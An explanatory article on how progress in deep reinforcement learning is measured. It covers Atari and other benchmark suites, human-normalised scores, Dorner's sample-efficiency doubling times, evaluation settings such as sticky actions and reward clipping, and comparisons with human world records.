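# Measuring progress in deep reinforcement learning

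## What is deep reinforcement learning, and what could count as progress in it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. The program tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that brought more reward, without being shown the correct one. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to turn what the program observes into a choice of action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) lists Atari video games, Go and poker among the field's early successes. Since 2024, AI companies have also used this kind of training to make language models better at mathematics and programming.

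Deep reinforcement learning papers mostly report progress as a higher score on a standard set of tasks. The significance of such a score depends on what went into producing it. A single video game can illustrate most of that process.

### The learning loop in Pong

In the Atari version of Pong, the agent (the learning system) moves the right-hand paddle against a computer opponent. The agent gets +1 when the opponent misses the ball and −1 when the agent misses it, and the first side to 21 points wins.

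The game is the agent's environment. It runs inside the Arcade Learning Environment, software that connects learning programs to an emulator of the old console (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, *The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). The software sends the agent a 160-by-210-pixel image of the screen and accepts one of 18 joystick actions in return. The reward is normally the change in the game's score since the last frame. Pong needs only six actions: stay, up and down, each with or without the fire button.

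In each turn of the loop, the agent observes the screen and chooses a move using its policy (the rule that maps observations to actions). The emulator then advances the game and returns a new screen and a reward. Agents normally act on every fourth frame and repeat the move in between, so at 60 frames a second they make 15 decisions a second. "One million samples" can therefore mean one million frames or four million, depending on whether the writer counts frames or agent steps.

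A full match is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return, which in Pong lies between −21 and 21. Most algorithms maximise a discounted version of it,

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won 100 decisions from now, or about seven seconds later, counts for 0.37 of a point won immediately. Published scores leave the discount out. As Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out, the number in the results table is therefore not quite the number that the algorithm was maximising.

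### What the neural network adds

Earlier Atari agents relied on features that people had designed, for example by subtracting the background, dividing the screen into tiles and noting which colours appeared in each tile. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced these features with a deep Q-network, or DQN, which takes the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one number per action. Each number, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the discounted return if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as it can afterwards. The policy is to take the action with the highest number, apart from a small share of random moves that keep the agent trying alternatives.

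To learn, the algorithm compares the network's estimate with a slightly better-informed one,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which is the reward that actually arrived plus the discounted value of the best action on the next screen. It adjusts the network's weights to narrow the gap. It also keeps a store of the latest million frames and learns from random draws out of that store, because consecutive frames look so alike that learning from them in order can destabilise the network.

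On Pong, random play averaged −20.4, the best earlier reinforcement learning method in the comparison averaged −17, and DQN averaged 20. Mnih and colleagues used one architecture and nearly identical settings on all seven games they tried, and this generality impressed people as much as the scores did. But only the training method carried over from game to game. Each game had its own network, trained from scratch, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

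### Runs, seeds and learning curves

A run is one complete training of an agent from scratch. Chance affects many parts of it, including the network's starting weights, the agent's exploratory moves and the past experiences sampled for training. A single number, the random seed, fixes these choices in the software. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce agents of quite different strength.

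A learning curve plots the average return against the number of samples so far. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) follows a typical routine for Atari, training a network for 200 rounds of a million frames each. After each round, the network plays at least 500,000 frames for evaluation, with its weights frozen. The procedure uses five seeds, and a game's final score is the average of fifty evaluations, one from each of the last ten rounds for each seed.

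The averaging is meant to reduce noise. Mnih and colleagues found their reward curves so noisy that the agent hardly seemed to be learning, even while the network's value estimates rose smoothly. The curves are noisy because a small change in the weights can send the agent into parts of the game it rarely saw before. A researcher who reports the peak of such a curve will report a higher score than one who reports its end.

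### The standard test suites

Most published results come from a handful of suites. The budgets below are the customary ones, per task, and papers do depart from them.

| Suite | Tasks | Usual training budget |
|---|---|---|
| Arcade Learning Environment | 57 Atari games (some papers use 55) | 200 million frames, or 50 million agent steps |
| Atari 100k | 26 of those games | 400,000 frames, or 100,000 agent steps |
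| MuJoCo | A small set of simulated bodies that must run, hop or swim | Often one to several million steps |
| DeepMind Control Suite | A few dozen control tasks on the MuJoCo simulator | Varies; often a million steps or more |
| Procgen | 16 games with computer-generated levels | 25 million steps on 200 levels (easy) or 200 million on 500 levels (hard) |

At 60 frames a second, 200 million frames is about 38 days of uninterrupted play. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) set the far smaller budget of Atari 100k because people pick up these games in minutes. This budget is 111 minutes of play, which is close to the practice time the professional games tester had before the sessions that set the human reference scores, according to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023).

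MuJoCo is a physics simulator. In its tasks, the agent applies continuous forces to the joints of a simulated body instead of moving a joystick, which makes the tasks a rough stand-in for robotics.

Procgen addresses a weakness of Atari, where agents are trained and tested on the same game. A program generates each Procgen level from a seed, varying the layout, graphics and positions of objects. The agent trains on a fixed set of levels and then, in the protocol described in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), is tested on levels drawn from the full range.

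### The human-normalised score

Raw scores do not compare across games. A good result is 20 in Pong and 20,000 in Kung-Fu Master. Researchers therefore rescale each game so that random play is 0 and a reference human is 1:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) used this formula in *From Pixels to Actions* to present a later version of DQN, which reached more than 75% of the professional's level in over half of 49 games.

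In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained several published agents on the Atari 100k budget. One of them, Simulus, learns a model of the game and practises inside it. On Pong it scored 20.8. The reference values are −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human, so the normalised score is (20.8 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 41.5 / 35.3, or 1.18. A perfect 21 would also round to 1.18, so there is almost no room left to measure improvement on Pong. On Breakout, where the references are 1.7 and 30.5, Simulus scored 161.5, or 5.55 when normalised. On Private Eye, an exploration game with references of 24.9 and 69,571.3, it scored 100, or 0.001 when normalised.

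The mean of these three scores is 2.24 and the median is 1.18. Both are above human level, though the agent has made almost no progress on one of the three games. Many papers now report the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of all run scores and averages the rest. This limits the effect of very high scores like those on Breakout, but it can also hide very low ones like those on Private Eye.

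The "human" in the formula is a single tester (the expert in the 2013 DQN paper scored only −3 on Pong). MuJoCo has no human score. *ANO* (2026), a paper on a new training algorithm, uses the score of an older algorithm, TD3, instead, so 1 means "as good as TD3".

### The same loop with a language model

The loop carries over to language models with few changes. The observation is a problem, such as one in algebra, plus what the model has written so far. Each action is the next piece of text. When the answer is complete, a program checks it against the known solution or, if the answer is code, runs it against a set of tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes rewarded answers more likely and failed answers less likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Textbooks have begun to teach it as part of the same subject. For example,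 *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers topics from DQN to reasoning models.

The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If a model gets six of eight sampled answers right on one problem and one of eight on another, its pass@1 over the two is (0.75 + 0.125) / 2, or about 44%. Pass@k allows k attempts at each problem and counts it as solved if any of them succeeds.

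Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a very different point than it does in Atari. An untrained Atari agent plays at random and scores about zero, so nearly all of its final score comes from training. A base model, meaning the language model before the reinforcement learning under study, has already learned from a vast amount of text and may solve a good part of the test without further training. Only the difference between the scores before and after reinforcement learning can show its effect, so measuring the base model is as important as measuring the finished one.

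### Five meanings of progress

The plainest meaning of progress is a higher final score after a fixed amount of training. Most headline claims are of this kind.

A second kind of progress is better sample efficiency, which means reaching a stated score with fewer samples. Researchers have measured its growth over the years on Atari. A more sample-efficient agent does not necessarily reach a higher final score. When Schwarzer and colleagues trained two agents from the Atari 100k literature, SPR and its successor SR-SPR, for ten times the usual budget, SR-SPR learned faster early on, but its lead had faded by the end.

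A third meaning of progress is needing less computation. It often conflicts with the second, because an algorithm can learn more from each sample by doing more computation on it. DQN updates its network once every four agent steps. BBF, the agent that Schwarzer and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes eight updates per step, 32 times as many, on a much larger network. BBF still used little computation compared with its rivals. It took ten hours on half of a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), while IRIS, which it outscored, took a week on the same hardware. A higher-scoring agent can also need far more computation than its rival. In tests by Lu and colleagues, DIAMOND scored 19.7 on Pong and DreamerV3 scored −5.5 after 100,000 steps each, but DIAMOND needed about 150 hours on one GPU and DreamerV3 needed about four.

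Progress can also mean more reliable training, so that most runs succeed. In the game Freeway, a chicken must cross a busy road. The agents TWISTER and STORM have published scores of 32 and 34 on it, but when Lu and colleagues retrained them with one seed each, they scored 0 and 0.2. One seed per agent is too few to show how often this happens, and details of the evaluation may have differed. But a run can fail on Freeway because the reward comes only after a complete crossing, so an agent that never crosses by chance gets no reward to learn from.

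The fifth meaning is ability on tasks outside the training, which covers two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the recipe works on new games when a researcher trains a fresh agent on each. Bellemare and colleagues tested this by tuning their methods on five games and evaluating them on fifty others, and Schwarzer and colleagues checked BBF's design in a similar way on 29 games outside Atari 100k. The other claim is that a trained agent can cope with situations it has never met. Procgen tests this second claim, but Atari mostly does not. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), written by the organisers of a Procgen competition, calls this "a significant flaw" in Atari.

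An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a researcher trains an old method A and a new method B on one game, ten times each, for 200 million frames per run.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final human-normalised score | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Frames until the mean score passes 1.0 | 80 million | 40 million |
| GPU-hours for a full run | 20 | 100 |
| Runs that end near zero | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
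| Mean score on levels not used in training | 0.9 | 0.6 |

B scores 20% higher than A and learns from half the data, and the paper's abstract could truthfully report both results. But B takes 20 GPU-hours to pass human level, while A takes 8. Also, no run of B finishes near its mean of 1.8, since seven finish around 2.55 and three around 0.05.

Method B is better when frames are limited, even counting its failed runs. Abandoning a bad run at 40 million frames and starting again brings B's average to about 57 million frames per success, compared with 80 million for A. Method A, the older one, is better if hardware is expensive or the agent will have to play levels it never trained on.

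## How fast has deep reinforcement learning improved by published results?

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) is the most thorough attempt to measure how fast the field has improved. It uses published results from 2015 to 2020 to track how quickly the number of samples agents need to reach a fixed score has fallen. On Atari, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score chosen. On simulated robots, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the agent received the simulator's internal state, such as joint angles and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it had to work from images.

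These rates are fast. For comparison, Moore's law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The reliability of the rates depends on how Dorner estimated them.

### Fixing the score and counting the samples

Dorner defines an algorithm's sample efficiency, for a given task and score, as $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of samples it needs to reach that score. This measure is easier to compare across tasks than the score after a fixed number of samples, which most papers use, because halving $S$ means the same thing on every task. An extra thousand points may be easy to get in one game and very hard in another, and nobody knows whether doubling a score means playing twice as well.

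He applied the measure to three groups of tasks: 57 Atari games, summarised by their median human-normalised score; five MuJoCo tasks, in which agents learn to control simulated bodies from internal state; and four DeepMind Control Suite tasks, in which agents learn from pixels.

Dorner used learning curves from published papers instead of training agents himself, because deep reinforcement learning results are hard to reproduce and many of the best algorithms had no verified public code. For each curve, he recorded how many samples it took to first cross the chosen score. He found papers through Google Scholar, then followed their comparisons to other papers until he found no new ones. For Atari, this left 13 algorithms with usable curves.

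He then tracked the record. Suppose one paper needs 200 million frames to reach the target score, a paper ten months later needs 100 million, and a third paper, after another ten months, needs 150 million. Dorner plots the third paper's date at 100 million, because that was still the best known result. He fits an exponential curve to these record values,

$$S^*(t) = S_0 \cdot 2^{-t/T},$$

where $S^*(t)$ is the smallest number of samples known to suffice at time $t$, and $T$ is the doubling time of sample efficiency. Including papers that failed to beat the record lets periods of stagnation count, and it stops one freak result from dominating the fit.

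### How firm are the doubling times?

For Atari, Dorner used the final scores of DQN, Double DQN, Dueling DQN and C51 as targets. DQN is the 2015 version of the agent described earlier, and Double DQN and Dueling DQN are early refinements of it. C51, from 2017, predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of only their average. Dorner also tried fitting only the papers that improved on the record, and treating the record as a continuous line up to August 2020 so that every month without progress counted.

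| Target score | Doubling time, all papers (months) | Record-setting papers only | Continuous record to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14.0 | 17.0 |
| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 42.6 |

The DQN figure of about 11 months changes fairly little with the method, but the C51 figure of 18 months can become anything from five weeks to three and a half years on the same data. This is because the measured record for C51's score changed only once in three years. A fit to record-setting papers alone has two points close together and gives a very fast rate, while the continuous fit is mostly a flat line. The higher scores have less data behind them, so the table is not evidence that progress is slower at higher scores.

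Doubling times vary even more for the simulated robots. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the doubling time was 24 months for a score of 1,000 but 8 months for a score of 3,000. The higher target gave the shorter doubling time on all five robots, the reverse of the Atari pattern. One likely explanation is that the earliest algorithms to reach a high score did so only at the end of a very long run, which left later algorithms a lot of room to improve. The average over all the state-based tasks was 11 months.

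For the pixel-based tasks the average was 5 months, but this trend covers less than three years because the Control Suite only appeared in 2018. Many of the papers on these tasks also aimed specifically to use fewer samples, which was less common on Atari.

Even the steadier Atari trend was uneven. Dorner found only marginal gains in the more than 18 months between Dueling DQN and C51. C51's way of predicting returns then led to a series of improvements, and the best sample efficiency in his 57-game data dates from 2018.

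### Did half the progress come from more data?

While algorithms were learning to use fewer samples, the most ambitious projects were using far more of them. The largest number of frames per game rose from 200 million for DQN in 2015 to 90 billion five years later, a factor of 450 and a doubling about every 7 months. In playing time, that is a rise from 38.6 days per game to 47.6 years. (Dorner's paper prints "38.6 hours" for the first figure. This is a slip, since 450 times 38.6 hours would be only about two years.)

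Researchers kept training times from growing by running many copies of the game in parallel. DQN took 9.5 days to get through its 200 million frames. MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind agent that learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead, got through 20 billion in 12 hours on tens of specialised chips, or about 1,900 times as many frames per second as DQN.

Dorner used this growth to estimate how much of the rise in Atari scores came from using more data. With no limit on frames, the best median score doubled every 12 months. Among agents that used exactly 200 million frames, it doubled every 23 months. Since progress was about twice as fast without the limit, he suggests that roughly half of it came from using more frames and the other half from better algorithms and more computation.

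The arithmetic is correct (12/23 is 52%), but both trend lines rest on a few record-setting results, and Dorner calls their slopes fairly uncertain. MuZero's results with two amounts of training data allow a rough check. Its median score was 2,041% of the human reference with 20 billion frames and 731% in a version that used 200 million. So 100 times the data brought 2.8 times the score, or about 0.22 doublings of the score per doubling of the data. If that ratio held throughout the period, doubling the data every 7 months would produce about 0.38 doublings of the score per year. That is nearly 40% of the unlimited trend, not far from Dorner's half.

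The check is imperfect, because the developers changed the 200-million-frame version to learn more from each stored frame. It also can't separate the contributions of data and algorithms, because each depended on the other. Dorner doubts that DQN would have improved at all with billions of frames, judging by the shape of its learning curve. The extra data became valuable only once researchers had algorithms that could use it, and those algorithms needed the data and hardware to perform at their best. "Half" therefore reasonably describes how much faster scores rose without the limit, but not how much progress would have remained if the extra data had never been available or if the algorithms had not improved.

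### What the learning curves leave out

Dorner acknowledges weaknesses in his data. Published curves are noisy, so using the first time a curve crosses a target favors lucky fluctuations. A single lucky curve can also remain the best result for years. The curves rarely reached the maximum scores reported in the same papers, and the gap was second largest for DQN, the starting point. This may make DQN look worse than it was and so exaggerate later progress.

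The most serious weakness is that later researchers may have tuned their algorithms more for sample efficiency, which would raise efficiency even without better algorithms. In most early papers, researchers aimed for a high final score and had little reason to save samples, since simulators produce them easily. Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combines several improvements to DQN, became more than ten times as sample-efficient at small sample budgets after other researchers retuned its settings, mainly by making it update its network more often. This put it ahead of SimPLe, a newer method built to save data. A tenfold gain equals about three years of progress at Dorner's 11-month doubling time.

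Dorner partly answers this objection. If early papers had wasted many samples, their results should lie well above his fitted lines, and they mostly don't. But he could not retune the old algorithms to check. Until someone does, his doubling times describe improvement in published results, which comes from both better algorithms and a growing interest in saving samples.

The counts also cover only the final training run, which can leave out much of the training. For example, OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 while its developers kept changing its network. Rerunning the training with the finished network design took less than a third as long. The omission may matter more now that researchers use learning to design the algorithms themselves. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe an update rule that a neural network discovered from the experience of a large population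 of agents, many of them playing the 57 Atari games. A count of the frames needed to train one new agent with this rule leaves out the frames used to discover it.

Dorner picked his tasks because they were popular, and tasks may stay popular because people keep making progress on them. He found too few results on real robots to measure a trend. One set of robot benchmarks had 31 citations, but only one of the citing papers reported a result on it.

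Finally, the trends cannot continue for long. On Walker Walk, where a simulated two-legged body learns to walk from images, the fitted curve implies that an agent will reach a score of 400 from a single sample within six and a half years of the last data in 2020, or by early 2027. Nobody expects an agent to learn to walk from one time step, so the exponential trend has to break down before that point, but Dorner's data don't show where.

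### Samples are not computation

Dorner compares his rates with a well-known 2020 result by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that every 16 months, it took half as much computation to train a network to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, on the photo-labelling test ImageNet. Dorner's figures of 11 months for DQN's score and 18 months for C51's fall on either side of that, so he concludes that the two fields progressed at comparable rates.

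But the two studies measure different things. The retuned Rainbow needed fewer samples but used up to 32 times as much computation on each one. Dorner thinks most of the improvements in his data required much less extra computation than that, and the network size stayed the same across the DQN variants that dominate his Atari results. Still, a field could double its sample efficiency every year without reducing the total computation it uses for training.

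The ImageNet work also includes an example of how quickly a particular cost can fall once people start to care about it. In DawnBench, an open contest for fast and cheap training, the cost of reaching a fixed ImageNet score fell by a factor of 184 between October 2017 and September 2018, or 88 if one starts from a cheaper early entry. Both figures are far larger than a 16-month halving time would predict.

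### Human-level scores from two hours of play

After Dorner's study, much of the interest in sample efficiency moved to Atari 100k, which limits agents to just under two hours of play per game. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues derived from MuZero in 2021, was the first agent whose median score on the benchmark exceeded the human reference. In 2023, BBF reached an interquartile mean of about 1.05 and a median of about 0.9 without EfficientZero's search through future moves.

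These results use a budget of 400,000 frames, one five-hundredth of DQN's. They are hard to compare with Dorner's Atari trend because his trend uses the median of 57 games, and the 26 in Atari 100k are easier. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that these 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory.

An agent's median score depends on which games are included. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) lists the results of six agents on each of the 57 Atari games after 200 million frames. DQN's median is 0.59 over all 57 games, but the same scores give a median of about 0.8 over the 26 games of Atari 100k. Rainbow's median rises from 1.5 to about 1.9. Switching from the 57 games to the 26 therefore produces an apparent gain of more than a quarter for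 both agents, with no change in the agents themselves.

Researchers can estimate the 57-game median from fewer games, but they need to choose the games for that purpose and fit weights to past results. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) uses two such subsets, of three and ten games. A plain median over the Atari 100k games is not corrected in this way.

Even papers that use the same games may use different human reference scores. On Krull, the human score is 2,665.5 points in the reference scores that Lu and colleagues used and 2,109.1 in those of *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025). The random-play score is 1,598 in both, so using the second reference roughly doubles every normalised score on that game.

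A fairer comparison uses only the 26 games and the date when an agent first matched DQN's score of 0.8 with 400,000 frames. EfficientZero did so in late 2021, 80 months after DQN. The drop from 200 million frames to 400,000 is about nine halvings, or one every 9 months. Using BBF instead of EfficientZero gives one every 11 months, the same as Dorner's figure for DQN's score.

So the old trend seems to have held until 2021 and perhaps until 2023. I would not put much weight on the exact match, since it depends on the statistic. DQN's interquartile mean on the 26 games, calculated from its average score on each, is about 1.2, slightly above BBF's. The DQN scores also come from a stricter version of the test, in which the emulator sometimes ignores the agent's new move and repeats the last one. And designers tuned the newer agents, but not DQN, for small budgets.

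Progress on this test appears to have slowed since then. Had efficiency kept doubling every 11 months after EfficientZero, an agent in late 2026 would match DQN after about 9,000 frames, or two and a half minutes of play. Recent agents still use the full two hours to reach similar scores. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, a 2025 paper on agents that learn a model of the game, named EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor to EfficientZero, as the record holder. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a median of 71% for its own agent, which also learns a model of the game, against 49% for the older DreamerV3. Its agent's mean is 157%. The choice between mean and median can also reverse a ranking. In the same comparison, DIAMOND has a higher mean than STORM (146% to 127%) but a lower median (37% to 58%).

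In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five BBF networks and averaged their estimates. This raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96, though with five runs per game some of the gap could be luck. To save computation, they ran both the single-network and combined agents with two network updates per step instead of BBF's usual eight. This weakened the BBF baseline, and the combined agent's 0.96 is still below the 1.05 BBF reached in 2023. The combined agent needed about eight times as much GPU time as the single network. Enlarging one network to the size of all five took 14 times as much and lowered the score to 0.72.

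These results don't give a new doubling time, because papers on Atari 100k report the score at the end of a fixed budget, whereas Dorner's method needs the number of frames each agent took to reach a fixed score. If an agent reached EfficientZero's level in half the frames, the usual results table would not show it.

### The 200-million-frame test since 2020

The larger test allows a more direct comparison because Clark and colleagues list old and new agents in one table, all tested on the same 57 games with the same budget, and report final scores instead of the best scores reached during training.

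| Agent | Year | Median human-normalised score | Games above the human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 0.59 | 19 |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 1.49 | 40 |
| MEME | 2023 | 8.31 | 51 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 8.33 | 49 |
| BTR | 2024 | 4.20 | 49 |
| BTR with RISE | 2025 | 6.13 | 50 |

The median rose by a factor of 14 in about eight years from DQN to MEME. It doubled roughly every two years, close to the 23 months that Dorner found for this budget. The table has no higher median after 2023. If the best median had doubled every 23 months from DQN's score, it would have reached about 30 by the end of 2025.

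Much of the rise may predate 2020, since MuZero had already reached 731% with 200 million frames in 2019. But it used the older test rules, in which the emulator carries out every move, so its score is not directly comparable with the others.

The two newest agents in the table were built for a different purpose. BTR is an improved Rainbow designed for a desktop computer, and RISE adds a form of memory to it that needs little computation. Clark and colleagues believe the combination is the strongest agent that one high-end desktop PC can train within a day. This progress in computation would not show up in a chart of record scores.

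A chart of medians would also miss progress on the hardest games. BTR with RISE has a median six times the human reference, yet it scores 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human gets 4,753, and 154 on Private Eye, where the human gets 69,571. It could reach human level on both games without changing its median, because both scores would still be below it. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tests an agent called Wayfarer on ten games of this kind. Wayfarer teaches itself longer sequences of behaviour, such as crossing a room, and can then choose one as a single decision. With 200 million frames per game, it achieved the best results on the ten games among agents that learn from one copy of the game at a time, and its largest gains came on games like Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

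## What does a benchmark score measure?

The agents compared so far all played "Atari", but that name covers many different tasks. Researchers use different settings for the layer of software between the emulator and the agent, often their library's defaults. Castro went through these settings and retrained DQN under several of them, with five seeds per variant, and found that its scores changed a lot.

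### The settings behind an Atari score

Frame skip, the number of frames each move lasts, is usually four, though the earliest Atari work used five. A longer skip leaves the agent with fewer decisions to learn but makes it slower to react.

Frame stacking sets how many recent screens the network receives at once. With four screens and a skip of four, the input spans 16 frames, or about a quarter of a second, so the agent has no record of anything earlier. Both settings had a big effect on DQN in Castro's tests. He takes this as a sign that one Atari screen does not hold everything an agent needs to choose its best move, although the mathematics behind most of these algorithms is based on the assumption that it does.

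The set of available actions also affects scores. Most libraries offer only the joystick actions that have distinct effects in a given game, which leaves eight of the 18 in the space shooter Phoenix. An agent exploring at random then wastes fewer moves on duplicate actions, and Castro found that DQN's scores depended on whether it had the reduced set or the full one.

Reward clipping limits every reward to between −1 and 1, so that one learning rate can work for games with very different scoring. A reward of 1,000 then counts the same as a reward of 1, which changes the best strategy in Bowling. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports an agent that avoided strikes and spares and knocked the pins down a few at a time, because many small rewards added up to more than one large reward after clipping.

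Finally, some libraries end a training episode when the player loses a life, and others end it only when the game is over. Ending the episode on a lost life can teach an agent to avoid dying, but it uses knowledge about the game that a general agent would not have. Among four popular libraries, this option is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium and on in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, so two students who run "DQN on Atari" with different libraries may be training on different tasks without knowing it. Castro found that this option, too, could change DQN's results a lot.

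His learning curves don't give one overall size for these effects, but Toromanoff and colleagues provide a rough figure. They retrained Rainbow with all 18 actions, no signal for lost lives, and an emulator that sometimes repeats the previous move. Its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the human world record. That drop of 1.6 percentage points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gain from DQN to Rainbow under matching rules, which took about two years of research. Not all of the drop comes from the rules, since the retraining also used new code and averaged recent games instead of reporting the best agent found during training.

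The choice of games can matter as much as the settings. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of the Atari games, and which agent ranked higher depended on the subset. He recommends tuning an algorithm on one set of games, comparing it with others on a separate set, and looking at each game individually instead of relying on an average.

### High scores without looking at the screen

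The original Atari console had no source of randomness, so each game starts in the same state and the same moves always produce the same result. An agent can do well by memorising a sequence of joystick moves and replaying it, without using the screen.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested the Brute, an algorithm that does this deliberately. It keeps a tree of every sequence it has tried, replays the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison with different rules, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

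To stop this, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. On every frame, the emulator ignores the agent's new move with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 0.75 \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.25 \end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the move the agent chooses and $A_t$ is the move the emulator carries out. The disturbance is small for an agent that responds to the screen, because a new move arrives only a third of a frame late on average. But errors accumulate for an agent that replays a fixed sequence. The chance that ten changes of direction all happen on time is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%.

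The table shows average scores after 50 million frames of training.

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scores about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. Adding sticky actions barely changes DQN's scores, but the Brute then scores lower than DQN on every game. This suggests that DQN was already responding to the screen, which the original scores could not have shown.

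Researchers had already tried a milder remedy, leaving the agent idle for a random number of frames at the start of each game. The delay makes no difference in Freeway, and other games are still predictable after it, so methods like the Brute still do well. Sticky actions are now the default in the Arcade Learning Environment.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, had the same weakness. It consists of 14 battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit and the team must defeat the game's built-in opponent. By 2022 the best algorithms won most of the battles almost every time. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only their own identity number and the current time step, so they could not see any allies or enemies. In several battles these agents won as often as agents with a normal view, and they failed to learn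 a good policy in only four.

Every battle began with the same units in nearly the same places. Finding a winning sequence of moves could still be hard, but once the agents had found one, they could mostly repeat it. Their near-perfect scores were therefore weak evidence that they could adapt to what they saw.

In SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues randomised the units and their starting positions. Agents that could not see the battlefield failed to learn a good policy in any battle. The ordinary algorithms did much better, but they rarely won when the enemy had extra units. They struggled even more in a variant where only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it, so its teammates have to infer where the enemy is.

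### Superhuman compared with whom?

An agent is usually called "superhuman" if it outscores one professional game tester, whose score is set as 100% on the human-normalised scale. Toromanoff and colleagues call this a beginner's baseline. They collected the world records for 58 Atari games and found that the median record was about 4,400% on this scale, compared with roughly 200% for Rainbow. An agent can therefore score twice "human level" and still be far below the best human players.

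They also removed the time limit on each game. Most papers stopped a game after 30 minutes, but Machado and colleagues stopped it after five. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so it scores six times as many points in 30 minutes as in five. A time limit can also hide differences between agents. On Atlantis and Video Pinball, several leading agents reached the limit and ended with almost the same score.

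World-record players often played for several hours. Toromanoff and colleagues let each game run for up to 100 hours, but ended it if the agent went five minutes without a reward. They needed the second rule because a bug sometimes froze the emulator in the tank game Battle Zone. In Asterix, another bug resets the score to zero after it reaches a million, so an almost perfect player could end up with a lower score than a weaker one.

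On a scale where random play is 0% and the world record is 100%, Rainbow's median score across games was 2.8% after 200 million frames. Rainbow-IQN, an improved version by Toromanoff and colleagues, reached 3.1%. Rainbow beat the record on three games and Rainbow-IQN on four. For most games these results come from a single training run, but random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap to the world record.

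The world records refute the claim that these agents played better than any human, but the 3% figure is a poor measure of how much worse they were. In a game where points accumulate steadily, a player who survives thirty times as long gets thirty times the score without necessarily being thirty times as skilled. A record is also the best result from many attempts by many people, whereas the agent's score is an average over 100 games.

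In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 outscored the human tester on all 57 Atari games in the usual suite, which renewed claims of superhuman play. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that to count as superhuman, an agent should have to beat human world records and learn as efficiently as people do. These are very different demands. BBF learns from about two hours of play but only roughly matches the tester, while the agents with the highest scores have trained on weeks or even years of play.

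### More data can reverse a ranking

In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) argues that the best algorithm after 200 million frames is not necessarily the best after 400,000, although researchers often assume it is. She compared seven older algorithms on Atari 100k, including Dueling DQN and three that learn a distribution of possible returns (C51, QR-DQN and IQN). The distribution-learning methods do best with 200 million frames, but with 400,000 frames Dueling DQN had a median human-normalised score of 0.23, compared with 0.09 for C51, 0.08 for QR-DQN and 0.05 for IQN.

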